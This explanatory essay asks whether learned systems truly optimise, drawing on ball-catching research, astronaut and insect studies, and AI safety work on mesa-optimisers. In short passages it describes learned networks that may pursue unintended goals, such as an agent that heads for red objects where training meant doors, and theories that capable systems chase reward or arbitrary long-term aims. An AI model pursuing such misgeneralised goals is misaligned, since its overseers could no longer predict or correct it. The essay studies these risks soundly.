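# Do learned systems optimise, or only act as if they do? Ball catching, motor skill and trained neural networks

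## What it means to act as if one optimises

To optimise is to choose the best available option by some measure, called the objective, such as the length of a route or the score in a game. A system shows as-if optimisation when an observer can predict its behaviour by assuming that it maximises an objective, whatever happens inside it. Examples include a fielder who runs to where the ball comes down and a trained computer program that wins at chess. Whether the system itself contains that objective and uses it to choose is a separate question, and the answer affects how we should expect the system to behave in circumstances nobody has yet observed. Economists and philosophers of language argued over versions of this question long before machine-learning researchers took it up.

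In a much-quoted passage of *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that a man who catches a ball behaves "as if he had solved a set of differential equations" to predict its path. The man need not know what a differential equation is. Dawkins added that, at some subconscious level, "something functionally equivalent to the mathematical calculations is going on". This second claim is about the man's brain rather than his behaviour, and a successful catch is weak evidence for it.

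In *Embodied Heuristics*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2021) quotes the passage in order to disagree with it. Even a simplified formula for the ball's height includes the launch angle, the launch speed, the ball's mass, air friction and gravity, and it leaves out wind and spin. He argues that estimating the angle and speed would be harder for the player than solving the formula. On his account, experienced players instead run so as to keep a visual angle steady, which brings them to the ball without their knowing where it will land. He adds that the as-if description gets the player's aim wrong. In a trajectory model the player is trying to find the landing point, but the rule players use only has to bring them and the ball together.

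Three claims are easily confused. The weakest is that a system's behaviour matches the solution of a problem, as when a man catching a ball ends up where the ball is. A stronger claim is that some internal process computes that solution. The strongest is that the system represents an objective and uses it to choose among options. Computing a solution does not imply having an objective. For example, a ballistics program computes where a shell will land without ranking possible landing points.

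### Behaviour that fits a rule

In a 1953 essay on method in economics, Milton Friedman defended claims of the weakest kind. He argued that one could predict an expert billiard player's shots very well by supposing that the player knew the formulas for the best directions of travel, judged every angle accurately by eye and calculated very quickly. Friedman trusted such predictions because a player who could not somehow reach much the same result would not be an expert, not because he believed that players really make these calculations. He made the same argument about leaves, which are arranged on a tree as if each one sought the most sunlight its neighbours allowed, and about firms, which behave as if they maximised expected returns.

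An as-if hypothesis holds only over some range of circumstances, and for Friedman stating that range is part of stating the hypothesis. The formula for bodies falling in a vacuum works for a compact ball dropped from a roof but fails badly for a feather. The mechanism matters even to someone who cares only about prediction, because a person who knows it often has a fair idea of where the formula will stop working, which is hard to tell from past success alone.

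Gigerenzer argues against Friedman that the two accounts of ball catching predict different behaviour. A player who had computed the landing point should run straight there and wait, while a player who holds an angle steady should arrive together with the ball. He also cites a review of expected-utility models, the standard as-if models of choice, which found that they predict new data poorly or not at all. This doesn't refute Friedman's principle that models should be judged by their predictions, but it suggests that ignoring the process can lead to poor predictions.

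The philosopher W. V. Quine's terms can describe this difference. *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (Quine, 1970) distinguishes behaviour that fits a rule from behaviour that a rule guides. Quine imagined two grammars of English that allow exactly the same sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from one grammar, boys at another learn it from the other, and all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides only the boys who learned it. Both also fit the speech of native English speakers without guiding it.

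Quine said that a rule fits behaviour if it describes the behaviour truly, but guides it only if it helps cause it. For a rule to guide speakers, he also required that they know it and be able to state it. By that standard no rule guides most outfielders, since, as Gigerenzer notes, they cannot explain how they catch. Quine was criticising the linguist Noam Chomsky's view that speakers unconsciously follow one particular grammar even where another would yield the same sentences. He did not rule this out, but he asked what evidence could decide between the two grammars. Collecting more sentences would not help, since both grammars allow the same ones. Asking speakers whether a phrase ABC divides into AB and C or into A and BC would not help either, because the linguist does not yet know what would make either answer right. The evidence would have to come from speakers' other dispositions,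 perhaps from which transformations or inferences they accept.

Chomsky is generally thought to have answered this criticism, though King argues in *Quine and Chomsky* that he did not. Either way, Quine's demand for evidence is fair, and it is easier to meet for an artificial neural network than for a speaker of English, because researchers can record and alter what happens inside the network.

### What training produces

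A neural network is a program made of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and passes on a number based on the sum. The numbers the units produce for a particular input are the network's activations. In a chess network, for example, the input numbers represent a position and the output numbers represent moves.

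A training procedure such as gradient descent sets the network's weights. It runs the network on many examples, scores the outputs, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that improves the score, which is called the training objective. In reinforcement learning, the examples are the network's own attempts at a task, and the score is the reward for those attempts. The result is a policy, a mapping from what the system observes to what it does. Once training ends and the weights are fixed, the network produces its outputs without using the training objective.

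In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when a policy of this kind is itself an optimiser. They defined an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. A trained network that meets this definition is a mesa-optimiser (*mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*), or internal optimiser. Whether a system qualifies depends on its internal algorithm, not its behaviour. A designer searched for a bottle cap shape that would keep water in, but the cap itself does no searching, so it is not an optimiser. An observer can still assign the cap an objective, because any behaviour is optimal under some scoring rule. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger described the definition as "very mechanistic"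 and granted that optimisation is notoriously hard to define.

Training a system on an objective does not by itself produce an internal optimiser. Training scores outputs, so two networks with the same outputs get the same score however they produce them. A few simple rules are enough to play perfect tic-tac-toe, and a network that has learned them does not need search. A model that stores a separate answer for every input can also score perfectly without being an optimiser. Training also does not settle which objective an internal optimiser would have. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, lists several rival proposals about what drives a capable system, including the pursuit of reward for its own sake and some almost arbitrary long-term goal. Each would produce behaviour that reinforcement learning favours.

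Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to show when search might pay. Suppose the environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own behaviour. Training has a budget of P bits of optimisation power, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. It can spend f(x) bits on building a search ability that then contributes x bits in whatever situation comes up. It spreads the rest of the budget over the N situations as ready-made habits. Each situation then receives

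(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total, and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this sum largest. Some invented numbers show the effect. Let P be 100 and f(x) be x². With two situations the best x is 1, and habits supply 49.5 of the 50.5 bits. With ten situations the best x is 5, and search supplies 5 bits of 12.5. The more varied the environment, the more of the work moves into the network itself.

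The paper says that the model rests on questionable simplifications, and real training does not pick x freely. Gradient descent makes small improvements, so it may never reach a working search if a half-built one is useless. A bias towards compact programs favours search, since a general path-finding routine is shorter than a list of every turn in a long maze. A penalty on computing time disfavours it, since search takes time at every use. Memory that persists between steps makes search easier. All of this was theory in 2019. The paper deliberately offered no worked example from an existing network, and it said that deciding whether a given network was an optimiser would be hard.

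### Search, stored answers and control

Two programs could each direct a driver around a town with twenty junctions. One holds a map with the length of every street. Given a start and a destination, it compares the lengths of the possible routes and returns the shortest. The other holds a table of 380 entries, one for each pair of different junctions taken as start and destination, and each entry gives the next turn. Its maker filled it in by running the map program on every pair. The two programs give the same directions on every journey, but only the map program is an optimiser by the 2019 definition. The table stores the results of earlier optimisation.

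In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge uses terms from Bayesian statistics to name the two ways of working. Let U(x, y) be how good answer y is to problem x. A direct optimiser finds the y that maximises U(x, y) afresh for each x. Amortised optimisation instead fits a function f in advance, over many problems and their solutions, so that f(x) immediately gives an answer close to the best. Unlike a lookup table, a trained network can also respond sensibly to problems that lie between the ones in its training, which makes it harder to tell apart from search. Mixtures are also common. The Go and chess programs that Hubinger and colleagues discuss combine a tree search written by programmers with learned heuristics.

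A system can also reach good outcomes through control, which needs neither search nor a stock of finished answers. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019), a reply to the 2019 definition, contrasts selection, in which a process can try many options, score each and keep the best, with control, in which a system gets only one path through the world and has to steer as it goes. Search is selection in this sense. Demski's standard example of control is a heat-seeking missile. A simpler one is the bacterium *E. coli*, which, as Gigerenzer describes it, either moves in a straight line or tumbles into a random new direction, and tumbles less when the concentration of food rises. It tends to end up near food without comparing destinations. The fielder who keeps an angle steady is following a control rule, which is a policy that holds some sensed quantity at a set value or rate without predicting the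 outcome.

Demski objects that the 2019 definition excludes controllers, including very effective ones. Ordinary thermostats represent a target temperature, while plants achieve far more complicated results with no apparent internal target. A guided missile might model its target's position and compute its course from a formula, but it would still fall outside the definition because it doesn't compare alternatives. A chess program counts as both a controller and a search system, because it has one game to play and searches before each move. Demski thinks a controller without search could still push powerfully towards a bad outcome, though not by explicit planning. He does not insist on one correct boundary and says he is still somewhat confused about the matter. This report uses the 2019 definition because it is clear about what to look for, namely a representation of an objective and a comparison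 of options, though a system without them may be no less capable.

### Four tests

Researchers have four main ways to find out whether a system optimises or only acts as if it does. They can change the situation, give the system more time, read out its internal state, or intervene on that state.

The simplest test is to change the situation. If a street in the town is closed and the map is corrected, the map program finds another route, while the table still directs the driver to the barrier. In machine learning, a difference between the situations in training and those met later is called a distribution shift. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in a maze, where every door in training is red. If the doors are then made blue, red objects are added, and the agent reliably heads for those objects, "it goes to doors" was the wrong description of what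 it had learned. This would not show that the agent represents redness as a goal, because a habit of turning towards red would produce the same behaviour. Success in a new situation is also ambiguous, since a large set of habits can work in many new situations. Plain failure is even harder to interpret, because the agent may not have recognised a blue door as a door.

Extra time should help a system that searches. A program that has compared ten routes may find a better one if it compares a hundred, whereas a lookup table gives the same turn however long one waits. Improvement shows that the extra computation is useful, but the system might be refining its estimate of where things are rather than comparing options. A system that doesn't improve may still be one that searches, because its search may already have finished or may run to a fixed depth. The test is also hard to apply to a network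 with a fixed number of layers, which does the same amount of computation on every input unless the researcher finds a way to run it for longer.

To read out a network's internal state, researchers record its activations and train a probe, a simple classifier that uses them to predict some fact, such as where an agent will be five moves later. If the probe predicts well on new cases, the activations carry that information. The probe has to be simple because a powerful one could compute the answer from whatever the activations contain. Even when a simple probe succeeds, the information it finds may have no effect on what the network does. For example, a network that sorts photographs of cats and dogs might carry a trace of the time of day, from the shadows, even if its sorting doesn't depend on it.

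Researchers can use interventions to test whether part of a network affects its behaviour. They change an activation or a weight and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted. In activation patching, they replace activations with those the same network produced on a different input. For example, they might copy across the activations that seem to encode "the goal is on the left" and see whether the agent turns left. The prediction needs to be that specific because damage to almost any part of a network changes something. If the behaviour doesn't change, a second pathway may be carrying the same information. A positive result shows that the activation affects behaviour, but not whether it does so as part of a plan, a habit or a control rule.

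The best way to test the strongest of the three claims, that the system represents an objective and chooses by it, is to change the objective. If we change the quantity that the map program adds up from length to toll, it returns the cheapest route for every journey, including journeys nobody has tried. No single change to the table has that effect, because altering one entry alters only one turn. To make the table favour cheap routes, someone would have to work out the new turns outside the table and write them in.

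## A fielder running to catch a fly ball

Researchers can't change a fielder's objective the way a programmer can replace street length with toll in a route program, so most of what they know about ball catching comes from changing the ball's flight and measuring how people run. The main dispute is whether fielders work out where the ball will land or only adjust their running to how the ball looks in flight.

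To calculate where a ball will land, a fielder would need, among other things, a precise estimate of its launch speed. McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, considered three balls launched at 45 degrees towards a fielder 45 metres away, at about 22, 24 and 26 metres per second. The slowest lands five metres in front of the fielder, the next lands at the fielder and the fastest lands five metres behind. After 0.84 seconds the three paths have barely separated, yet by then the fielders in their study had set off in the right direction on 74 per cent of catches. They also cite an estimate that air resistance can cut the distance of a well-hit baseball by up to 40 per cent. Spin adds lift, and physicists' formulas give different amounts for it. Nathan and colleagues compared two that match at low speeds but differ by a factor of about three near 100 miles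 per hour.

### The view from the landing point

In 1968 Chapman published a geometrical result that seemed to make all these quantities unnecessary. Suppose the ball leaves at eye height with horizontal speed u and vertical speed v, and ignore the air. After t seconds it has travelled a distance ut and stands at height vt − gt²/2, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. It returns to eye height at time T = 2v/g, so the height can also be written as (g/2) t (T − t). For a fielder waiting at the landing point, the ball is still a horizontal distance u(T − t) away. The tangent of the gaze angle α, measured upwards from the horizontal, is the height divided by that distance:

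tan α = (g/2) t (T − t) / [u (T − t)] = gt / 2u

The time remaining cancels, so tan α rises at the constant rate g/2u. If u and v are both 20 metres per second, the ball stays in the air for 4.08 seconds and lands 81.5 metres away. Fielders in three places would see the following values of tan α.

| Time | At the landing point | Ten metres too deep | Ten metres too shallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.245 | 0.211 | 0.293 |
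| 2 seconds | 0.490 | 0.395 | 0.646 |
| 3 seconds | 0.736 | 0.503 | 1.37 |

For a fielder standing at the landing point, the tangent increases at a constant rate, so its acceleration, often called optical acceleration, is zero. The acceleration is negative if the ball will drop in front of the fielder, who needs to come in, and positive if it will pass overhead and the fielder needs to go back. Air resistance makes the formula inexact, but McLeod and Dienes had shown in earlier work that the sign remains a reliable guide for a stationary fielder on almost any flight.

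### Running to keep the rate constant

Chapman also considered a moving fielder. Suppose she starts ten metres too deep and runs in at 2.45 metres per second, the constant speed that brings her to the landing point at the same time as the ball. The horizontal gap between her and the ball then closes at a steady 22.45 metres per second, and the tangent again rises at a constant rate, 0.218 per second. Chapman suggested that fielders reach the ball by finding the constant speed at which the optical acceleration disappears.

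McLeod and Dienes thought this explanation was incomplete. Real balls don't follow parabolas, and to choose the right constant speed at the start, a fielder would already have to know where and when the ball will land. They kept the idea that the fielder cancels the acceleration of the tangent of the gaze angle, but dropped the requirement to run at a constant speed. They argued that a fielder can miss in two ways. If the ball drops in front of the fielder, the gaze angle and its tangent fall to zero. If it goes overhead, the angle reaches 90 degrees, where the tangent is infinite. A fielder who keeps the tangent rising at a steady rate avoids both, because the tangent is still positive and finite at the end of the flight. Since the tangent is height divided by distance, the distance must reach zero when the height does, so the fielder meets the ball.

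This argument holds whatever the shape of the path, so drag doesn't matter, and it holds for any steady rate the fielder keeps to. If the fielder who is ten metres too deep stands still for the first second, the tangent is by then rising at 0.201 per second. To hold it at that rate, she has to run forward 2.1 metres in the next second, 3.6 metres in the one after, and 4.3 metres in the time that remains. She reaches the landing point at the same time as the ball, still running at about four metres per second. She never needs to know where that point is. She only has to speed up when the tangent's acceleration turns negative and slow down when it turns positive, or the reverse if she is running backwards. This works only if she is fast enough and the ball is coming towards her.

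Any way of running that keeps the angle between 0 and 90 degrees ends in a catch. The advantage of the steady rate is that people can do the running it requires. *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (Belousov, Neumann and colleagues, 2016) quotes the popular version of the rule from a 2007 book by Gigerenzer: "adjust your running speed so that the angle of gaze remains constant". This works once the ball is falling, but not while it is rising. A fielder who is ten metres too deep would have to retreat 45 metres between one and two seconds into the ball's flight to stop her angle from growing, when she ought to be coming in. If the ball is going to land behind her, she would follow the same rule past the landing point and then back again.

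McLeod and Dienes also considered a rule in which the angle itself, rather than its tangent, rises at a constant rate. A fielder following that rule would run back too slowly, and the ball would pass overhead on flights that skilled fielders are known to catch. Because the tangent grows faster and faster as the angle nears 90 degrees, the angle has to rise more and more slowly to keep the tangent rising at a constant rate. So "keeping an angle steady", the usual summary of what Gigerenzer calls the gaze heuristic in *Embodied Heuristics*, only loosely describes how people catch.

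### Balls hit to one side

A ball that is not coming straight at the fielder raises a second problem, and researchers disagree about how people solve it. *How baseball outfielders determine where to run to catch fly balls* (McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser, 1995) notes that people seem poor at telling one acceleration from another, and proposes that fielders replace the problem of timing with one of shape. Let β be the horizontal angle, as the fielder sees it, between the ball and the place it came from. A fielder who runs so that tan α / tan β stays constant will see the ball climb along a straight slanting line. In this account, called the linear optical trajectory account, a single relation controls movement in both directions, and the fielder never has to judge an acceleration.

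When the ball comes head-on, β stays at zero, so there is no slant to preserve. *Implicit knowledge and motor skill* (Reed, McLeod and Dienes, 2010) points out that the only strategy the linear account provides for those balls is cancelling optical acceleration. The worry about human eyesight may also be overstated. McLeod and Dienes cite two analyses in which a system with the known limits of human vision runs as fielders do. They add that a fielder need not compute a tangent and could instead let the gaze rise more slowly as it gets steeper.

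McLeod, Reed and Dienes offered a generalised account in 2006 that treats depth and sideways movement separately. Fielders control their depth by cancelling optical acceleration, as before. They control their sideways movement by keeping the ball's bearing, its horizontal direction from them, roughly constant, speeding up or slowing down if it drifts towards one side of their view. A fielder who is already at the right depth but off to one side may therefore get across early and wait for the ball, so waiting under a ball is not proof that the fielder predicted where it would land.

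### The running experiments

McLeod and Dienes filmed six skilled catchers, including a professional footballer and a professional cricketer. A bowling machine 45 metres away fired about 50 balls towards each man at an angle of 45 degrees and at speeds that varied unpredictably between about 20 and 25 metres per second. They read each fielder's position from the film at 0.12-second intervals and calculated the ball's position from its launch and landing, with a drag term fitted to the measured flights.

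The fielders were still moving when they made the catch, unless they had only a metre or two to cover. Their speeds followed no common pattern. They accelerated all the way on long runs, but accelerated and then slowed down on short ones, so Chapman was wrong that fielders run at a constant speed. The runs did share an optical acceleration close to zero. The researchers fitted a line to the acceleration over the course of each run, and in a sample of 42 catches only three lines differed reliably from zero. Because failing to find a difference is weak evidence by itself, they also calculated the optical acceleration a fielder would have seen on a run that missed the ball by two metres. In the runs they plotted, the real values stayed well inside those limits.

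In a second experiment, the machine fired at 64 degrees, so that the ball landed about as far away as some of the earlier ones but took four seconds instead of three. It carried 36 metres, and would have carried about 46 in a vacuum. The fielder ran more slowly and arrived at the same time as the ball, rather than using the extra second to get there early. McLeod and Dienes noted that the strategy doesn't supply a landing point, but that fielders might know the landing point anyway and not use it, which the experiment didn't test.

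All the main theories predict that a fielder will take a similar path to an ordinary fly ball and catch it. *Catching fly balls in virtual reality* (Fink, Foo and Warren, 2009) distinguished between the theories by using virtual balls whose flight broke the laws of physics.

In the experiment described in Brown Alumni Magazine's *How to Catch a Fly Ball* (2010), players wore a headset and ran freely in a space forty feet square while researchers recorded the positions of head and glove. In mid-flight the computer altered the ball's vertical motion. A fielder who had already predicted the landing point from the early flight should run to the wrong place. One who was preserving a straight optical line should shift sideways, because a change in α calls for a matching change in β. One who was cancelling optical acceleration should change only their forward or backward speed. Fink and colleagues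 report that the results fitted the cancellation account and went against the other two. Warren told Brown University (2010) that this contradicted the popular view that people carry a model of the world's physical laws in their heads. The experiment doesn't rule out that view, because a fielder who kept revising a prediction would also have responded to the change.

Fielders' mistakes are also evidence of how they track the ball. *Paradoxical pop-ups* (McBeath, Nathan and colleagues, 2008) studies very high balls with so much spin that their paths form loops or sharp points near the top. After the peak, the spin makes the ball move forwards faster instead of letting it slow down. According to the paper, even professionals dance back and forth under these balls because the paths give misleading optical signals. Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015) cite this work as evidence that fielders keep cancelling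 optical acceleration even in such extreme cases. A good calculation of the path that included spin would not make fielders move back and forth like this, though a poor one might.

### What catchers can report

Reed and colleagues asked whether people know how they catch a ball. In their first experiment, 18 people who rated themselves above average at ball games explained how they would know whether to move. The only one who mentioned the angle of gaze was a physics student, who was working the problem out on the spot and was wrong about how the angle is used. Others credited experience or said that they judged where the ball reached its highest point. This second explanation can't be right, because fielders set off before the ball gets there, and nothing in the view of an approaching ball shows when it does.

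In the second experiment, 24 students described how their gaze would move as they watched various balls. Nearly all were right about balls that fell short or flew overhead. When a ball is caught at eye level, the catcher's gaze rises all the way, but most of the students thought theirs would go up and then down, so average accuracy fell to 28 per cent. They were as confident about this wrong answer as about the right ones. In the third experiment, nine people caught real balls while attending to their gaze, and then picked a description from a list. On the catch closest to eye level, only one picked the correct description, and two said that their gaze had dropped sharply at the end.

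These results count against the idea that fielders consciously follow the rule, but not against unconscious prediction, which would be just as hard to report. Dawkins had described his calculation as subconscious. Reed and colleagues suppose that the rule is held in the strengths of neural connections and not as a sentence that a person could recite. In support they describe an artificial network, built by McLeod and Maass in 2003, that took the changing gaze angle as input and produced an acceleration forwards or backwards. McLeod and Maass kept the variants that got closest to the ball, mixed their structures and repeated this. After about 50 rounds the network was meeting the ball by the same strategy as people. Although the training objective was closeness to the ball, the network learned a way of responding to an angle, and nothing in the task required it to represent closeness or compare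 one run with another.

### The same run from an optimiser

Belousov and colleagues came at the problem from the other side. They wrote a simulated catcher that really does optimise, and then checked whether its runs obeyed the known rules. The catcher has a model of the ball's flight, a parabola disturbed by random noise. It sees the ball with some error, which grows as the ball moves away from the centre of its gaze, and it runs more slowly backwards than forwards. At each step it searches for the sequence of pushes and turns of the head with the lowest total cost:

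cost = w₀ × (expected final gap)² + w₁ × final uncertainty + w₂ × uncertainty along the way + effort

The expected final gap is the distance between catcher and ball at the end of the flight, and the weights w₀, w₁ and w₂ set how much each term counts. None of the terms in the cost function contains a tangent. The catcher carries out only the first action in the best sequence, then observes the ball again and replans. This catcher is plainly an optimiser by the 2019 definition from Hubinger and colleagues, because it has an explicit objective and uses search.

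The researchers first copied a human experiment in which the ball flew 15 metres in three seconds and the catcher started about six metres from where it would land. The simulated catcher kept its eyes on the ball, and its run showed all the regularities reported in the literature. The tangent rose in a nearly straight line, the bearing stayed within about five degrees, and the ratio from the linear optical trajectory account held. Because one optimiser satisfied all the rules at once, it is hard to use such runs to tell which rule a catcher follows.

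They then launched a ball that the catcher could not reach by running backwards or sideways. The catcher turned away, sprinted, and looked round again when it was close. None of the rules described this run, even in its final stretch. In further simulations the researchers varied the reaction delay and the reliability of the catcher's predictions. The catcher ran straight for the predicted spot when the delay was long and its predictions were reliable, but kept turning back to look when they were unreliable. A delay of 0.2 seconds matters little to an outfielder with three seconds to spare, but the player who crouches behind the batter has only a fraction of a second and may have to rely on prediction.

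Belousov and colleagues conclude that what looks like a rule of thumb "is actually the optimal solution" to a control problem. This is a good result about behaviour, and Friedman would have welcomed it. It explains why the rule is useful: someone with imperfect eyesight who wanted to catch the ball without wasted effort would run in much the same way. It also gives the range over which the rule and the optimum agree, which Friedman considered part of any as-if hypothesis. But it doesn't show that people solve the control problem. Their simulated catcher searches at every step, while the network that McLeod and Maass evolved produces the same kind of run by mapping an angle to an acceleration. In Quine's terms, both descriptions fit the fielder, but the simulation doesn't show which of them, if either, guides the run.

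Balls that force the catcher to turn away can test the two explanations, because their predictions differ there, but there is little evidence about what people do. Belousov and colleagues quote an older remark that the best outfielders can turn their backs, run to the landing point and wait. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* (Postma, den Otter and Zaal, 2014) recounts a similar claim about the baseball player Willie Mays, and notes that little research had tested whether fielders need to keep watching the ball. The reviews published by NIPS (2016), the conference that accepted the simulation paper, point out that the paper contains no new data from human catchers. One reviewer added that another simple rule might produce the turn and sprint, such as starting to run forwards whenever some angle changes too quickly. If so, a fielder who turned away would refute the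 known rules without showing that anything was being optimised.

The reviewers also asked how far the results depended on the chosen weights, and noted that the planning is only approximately optimal. Both points are fair, though the cost function is a natural one and the catching rules were not built into it. A 2025 review, *Computational elements of natural vision*, presents the simulation as an answer to how people would decide when to switch from one catching rule to another. A single optimiser needs no separate mechanism for switching, which makes the explanation simpler, but the simulation does not measure what people do.

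### Changing gravity

The most recent direct test gives prediction better support. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, put people in a virtual world where gravity could be 10 per cent stronger or weaker than on Earth. A fielder who predicts the ball's flight needs a value for gravity and should make characteristic errors if that value is wrong, whereas a rule that uses only what the fielder sees of the ball doesn't include gravity.

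Their model is an internal model, meaning a process whose predictions of how the world will change affect action. If the ball's true size is known, its apparent size gives its distance. The distance multiplied by the rate at which the gaze rises gives the ball's vertical speed at launch, and twice that speed divided by g gives the flight time. The model uses similar quantities to estimate where the ball will come down. It then moves the fielder at the average speed needed to get there in the time left, and keeps updating the estimates as the fielder moves.

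The researchers analysed data from eleven people, each of whom faced 900 balls launched from 40 metres away and landing three metres from where they stood. Stronger simulated gravity made people's paths more curved when the ball landed in front of them and less curved when it landed behind. The predictive model reproduced this pattern. A controller based on the generalised rule of McLeod, Reed and Dienes did not, because it changed the two kinds of path symmetrically, and giving it extra adjustable parameters didn't help. The predictive model fitted best when its value for gravity was a weighted average of about 81 per cent the simulated value and 19 per cent the Earth's, so people were apparently picking up most of the change in gravity from what they saw.

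This doesn't contradict the virtual-reality experiment of 2009. Aguado and López-Moliner note that their model and the generalised rule are nearly indistinguishable under normal gravity, so results that favoured the rule over a single early prediction don't count against a continually updated one. But the new result calls for caution, because the simulation left out air resistance and the runs were short. The headset also hid the ball for the last tenth of its flight, and people had to press a button when they thought it had come down, which may have encouraged them to predict. Ball size, which the model also relies on, had only a marginal effect on the paths. Still, the difference in the curves is hard to explain with a rule that leaves out gravity.

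Even if this model is right, it does not make the fielder an optimiser in the 2019 sense. The fielder would compute where and when to meet the ball and run there, without comparing possible runs. Fielders seem more likely to compare options when deciding whether to go for the ball at all. Cancelling optical acceleration does not show them whether they can reach the ball until it is too late, and Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, concluded that people do not use this method to judge whether a ball is reachable. Aguado and López-Moliner suggest that an early estimate of place and time would explain why fielders seem to know so quickly.

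## Catchers that predict: weightlessness, dragonflies and bats

Aguado and López-Moliner changed simulated gravity by only a tenth, in a virtual-reality headset. In a 2001 study, McIntyre, Zago, Berthoz and Lacquaniti had already gone further by having astronauts catch balls in orbit, where a ball launched towards the hand keeps its starting speed instead of accelerating. If people time a catch only from what they see, they should catch this ball easily. If they also rely on a stored expectation that things speed up as they fall, they should move too early.

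### Catching in orbit

*Does the brain model Newton's laws?*, a short review by Faint (2001) with the same title as the paper, describes the design. A 400-gram ball started 1.6 metres above the catcher's outstretched hand and moved down towards it at 0.7, 1.7 or 2.7 metres per second. On Earth the catchers timed their responses well, rotating the forearm about 200 milliseconds before contact. In orbit, anticipatory activity in the biceps peaked earlier relative to the ball's arrival.

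The direction of this error matters because other ways of timing the catch would not produce it. Faint notes that human vision estimates velocity well but acceleration poorly. A catcher might therefore divide the ball's remaining distance by its current speed and move when the result is 0.2 seconds. In orbit this timing is exactly right, because the ball's speed never changes. On Earth the ball speeds up in that time, so the catcher moves about 0.03 seconds late at all three launch speeds. A catcher who could see acceleration accurately would time the catch correctly in both places.

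A catcher who assumes Earth's gravity will time a catch correctly on Earth but move too early in orbit. Gravity would carry the ball an extra 0.196 metres in 0.2 seconds, so in orbit this catcher moves when the ball is still 0.196 metres further away than it should be. If the ball travels at a constant speed v, the catcher is 0.196/v seconds early.

| Launch speed | Flight time on Earth | Flight time in orbit | How early a catcher who assumes gravity moves in orbit |
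|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 m/s | 0.50 s | 2.29 s | 0.28 s |
| 1.7 m/s | 0.42 s | 0.94 s | 0.12 s |
| 2.7 m/s | 0.36 s | 0.59 s | 0.07 s |

These figures are only a rough guide, because they ignore air resistance and give every catcher the same 0.2-second lead. Of these imaginary catchers, only the one who assumes gravity makes the astronauts' mistake. Any of them could make a good catch on Earth, give or take a few hundredths of a second, so the mistake in orbit is more informative. The ball did not accelerate and the astronauts felt weightless, so the acceleration they allowed for must have come from something they brought with them.

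On later trials the premature movement shrank, and another upward movement appeared just before impact. This looks more like suppressing an old response while learning a new one than lowering an estimate of gravity, which would have shifted the whole movement later. After 15 days the catchers still anticipated the ball much as they would on Earth, according to *Gravity and Known Size Calibrate Visual Information to Time Parabolic Trajectories*. The same review says that in later virtual-reality experiments people adapted to arbitrary gravities within a few trials, though they still did worse than under normal gravity.

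McIntyre and colleagues suggested that the cabin was partly responsible. Spacelab, where the astronauts worked, had recognisable floors, ceilings and overhead lights, and the astronauts mostly stayed upright, so they kept a strong sense of up and down. An experiment by Senot and colleagues complicates this explanation. They tested people on an aircraft that flies in arcs to produce short spells of weightlessness. *Gravity as a Strong Prior* reports that, during those spells, people expected balls moving downwards to slow down and balls moving upwards to speed up, as if gravity had reversed. The review's preferred explanation involves the otoliths, the gravity sensors of the inner ear, which react when the stronger-than-normal gravity before each weightless spell suddenly ends. If that is right, the expectation varies with signals from the inner ear. It is still an expectation, because the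 catcher can't use those signals to predict how a particular ball will move without an assumption about how things fall.

### The objection from simplicity

In 2007 Baurès and colleagues argued that none of this was necessary. They advised researchers to use Occam's razor rather than "internalize Newton's law". They proposed that catchers use vision to time the catch, updating their timing continuously until the ball arrives. This would work for any approaching object, falling or not, and would require no knowledge of gravity.

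Zago, McIntyre and colleagues replied in *Internal models and prediction of visual gravitational motion* (2008) that this account overlooks delays. People take roughly 100 to 200 milliseconds to turn what they see into a movement. On Earth, the slowest ball in the astronaut experiment reaches the hand at 5.6 metres per second and covers the last half metre in about 100 milliseconds. Whatever the catcher sees during that half metre comes too late to use, so some process has to make up for the delay. A predictive model of gravity's effect on the ball would do so.

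The reply shows that catchers have to extrapolate, but not that they extrapolate with gravity. A catcher who assumed that the ball would keep its present speed for another 150 milliseconds would misplace it by only 11 centimetres and mistime it by about two hundredths of a second. The result from orbit is better evidence that catchers use gravity than the delay argument is. A visual guide that updates until contact should work best on a ball whose speed never changes, yet the astronauts made errors with such a ball. A lifetime on Earth may have tuned the guide so that people move a little sooner than vision alone would suggest, but that tuning would be another form of stored expectation about gravity.

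Baurès, Benguigui and colleagues (2009), in *Intercepting real and simulated falling objects*, then asked what difference it makes whether the falling object is real. The question is fair because much of the later evidence comes from virtual balls.

### The dragonfly's head

Many predators fly to where their prey will be, but this is weak evidence that they predict its path. A pursuer can intercept a target by following a control rule called proportional navigation, in which it turns at a rate proportional to how fast its line of sight to the target is rotating. It doesn't need to estimate where they will meet. Fabian, Sumner and colleagues (2018), in *Interception by two predatory fly species is explained by a proportional navigation feedback controller*, reconstructed the flights of a robber fly that hunts against the open sky and a killer fly that hunts at close range against clutter,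 and found that the rule accounts for both.

Dragonflies that hunt from a perch catch 83 to 97 per cent of their prey, according to *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies*. Their paths resemble proportional navigation, but they resemble several other guidance rules just as well, so the paths can't show whether the insects predict anything. Researchers looked for evidence in the head instead.

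Earlier work had suggested that dragonflies steer by holding the prey's image still on the eye. But Leonardo pointed out in *Guidance laws underlying prey capture in the dragonfly* that nobody had measured the head's position in three dimensions during flight. Mischiati, Lin and colleagues noted in *Active head control and its role in steering during dragonfly interception flights* that the image also drifts when the dragonfly itself turns. A dragonfly that treated every drift as movement by the prey would react to its own steering.

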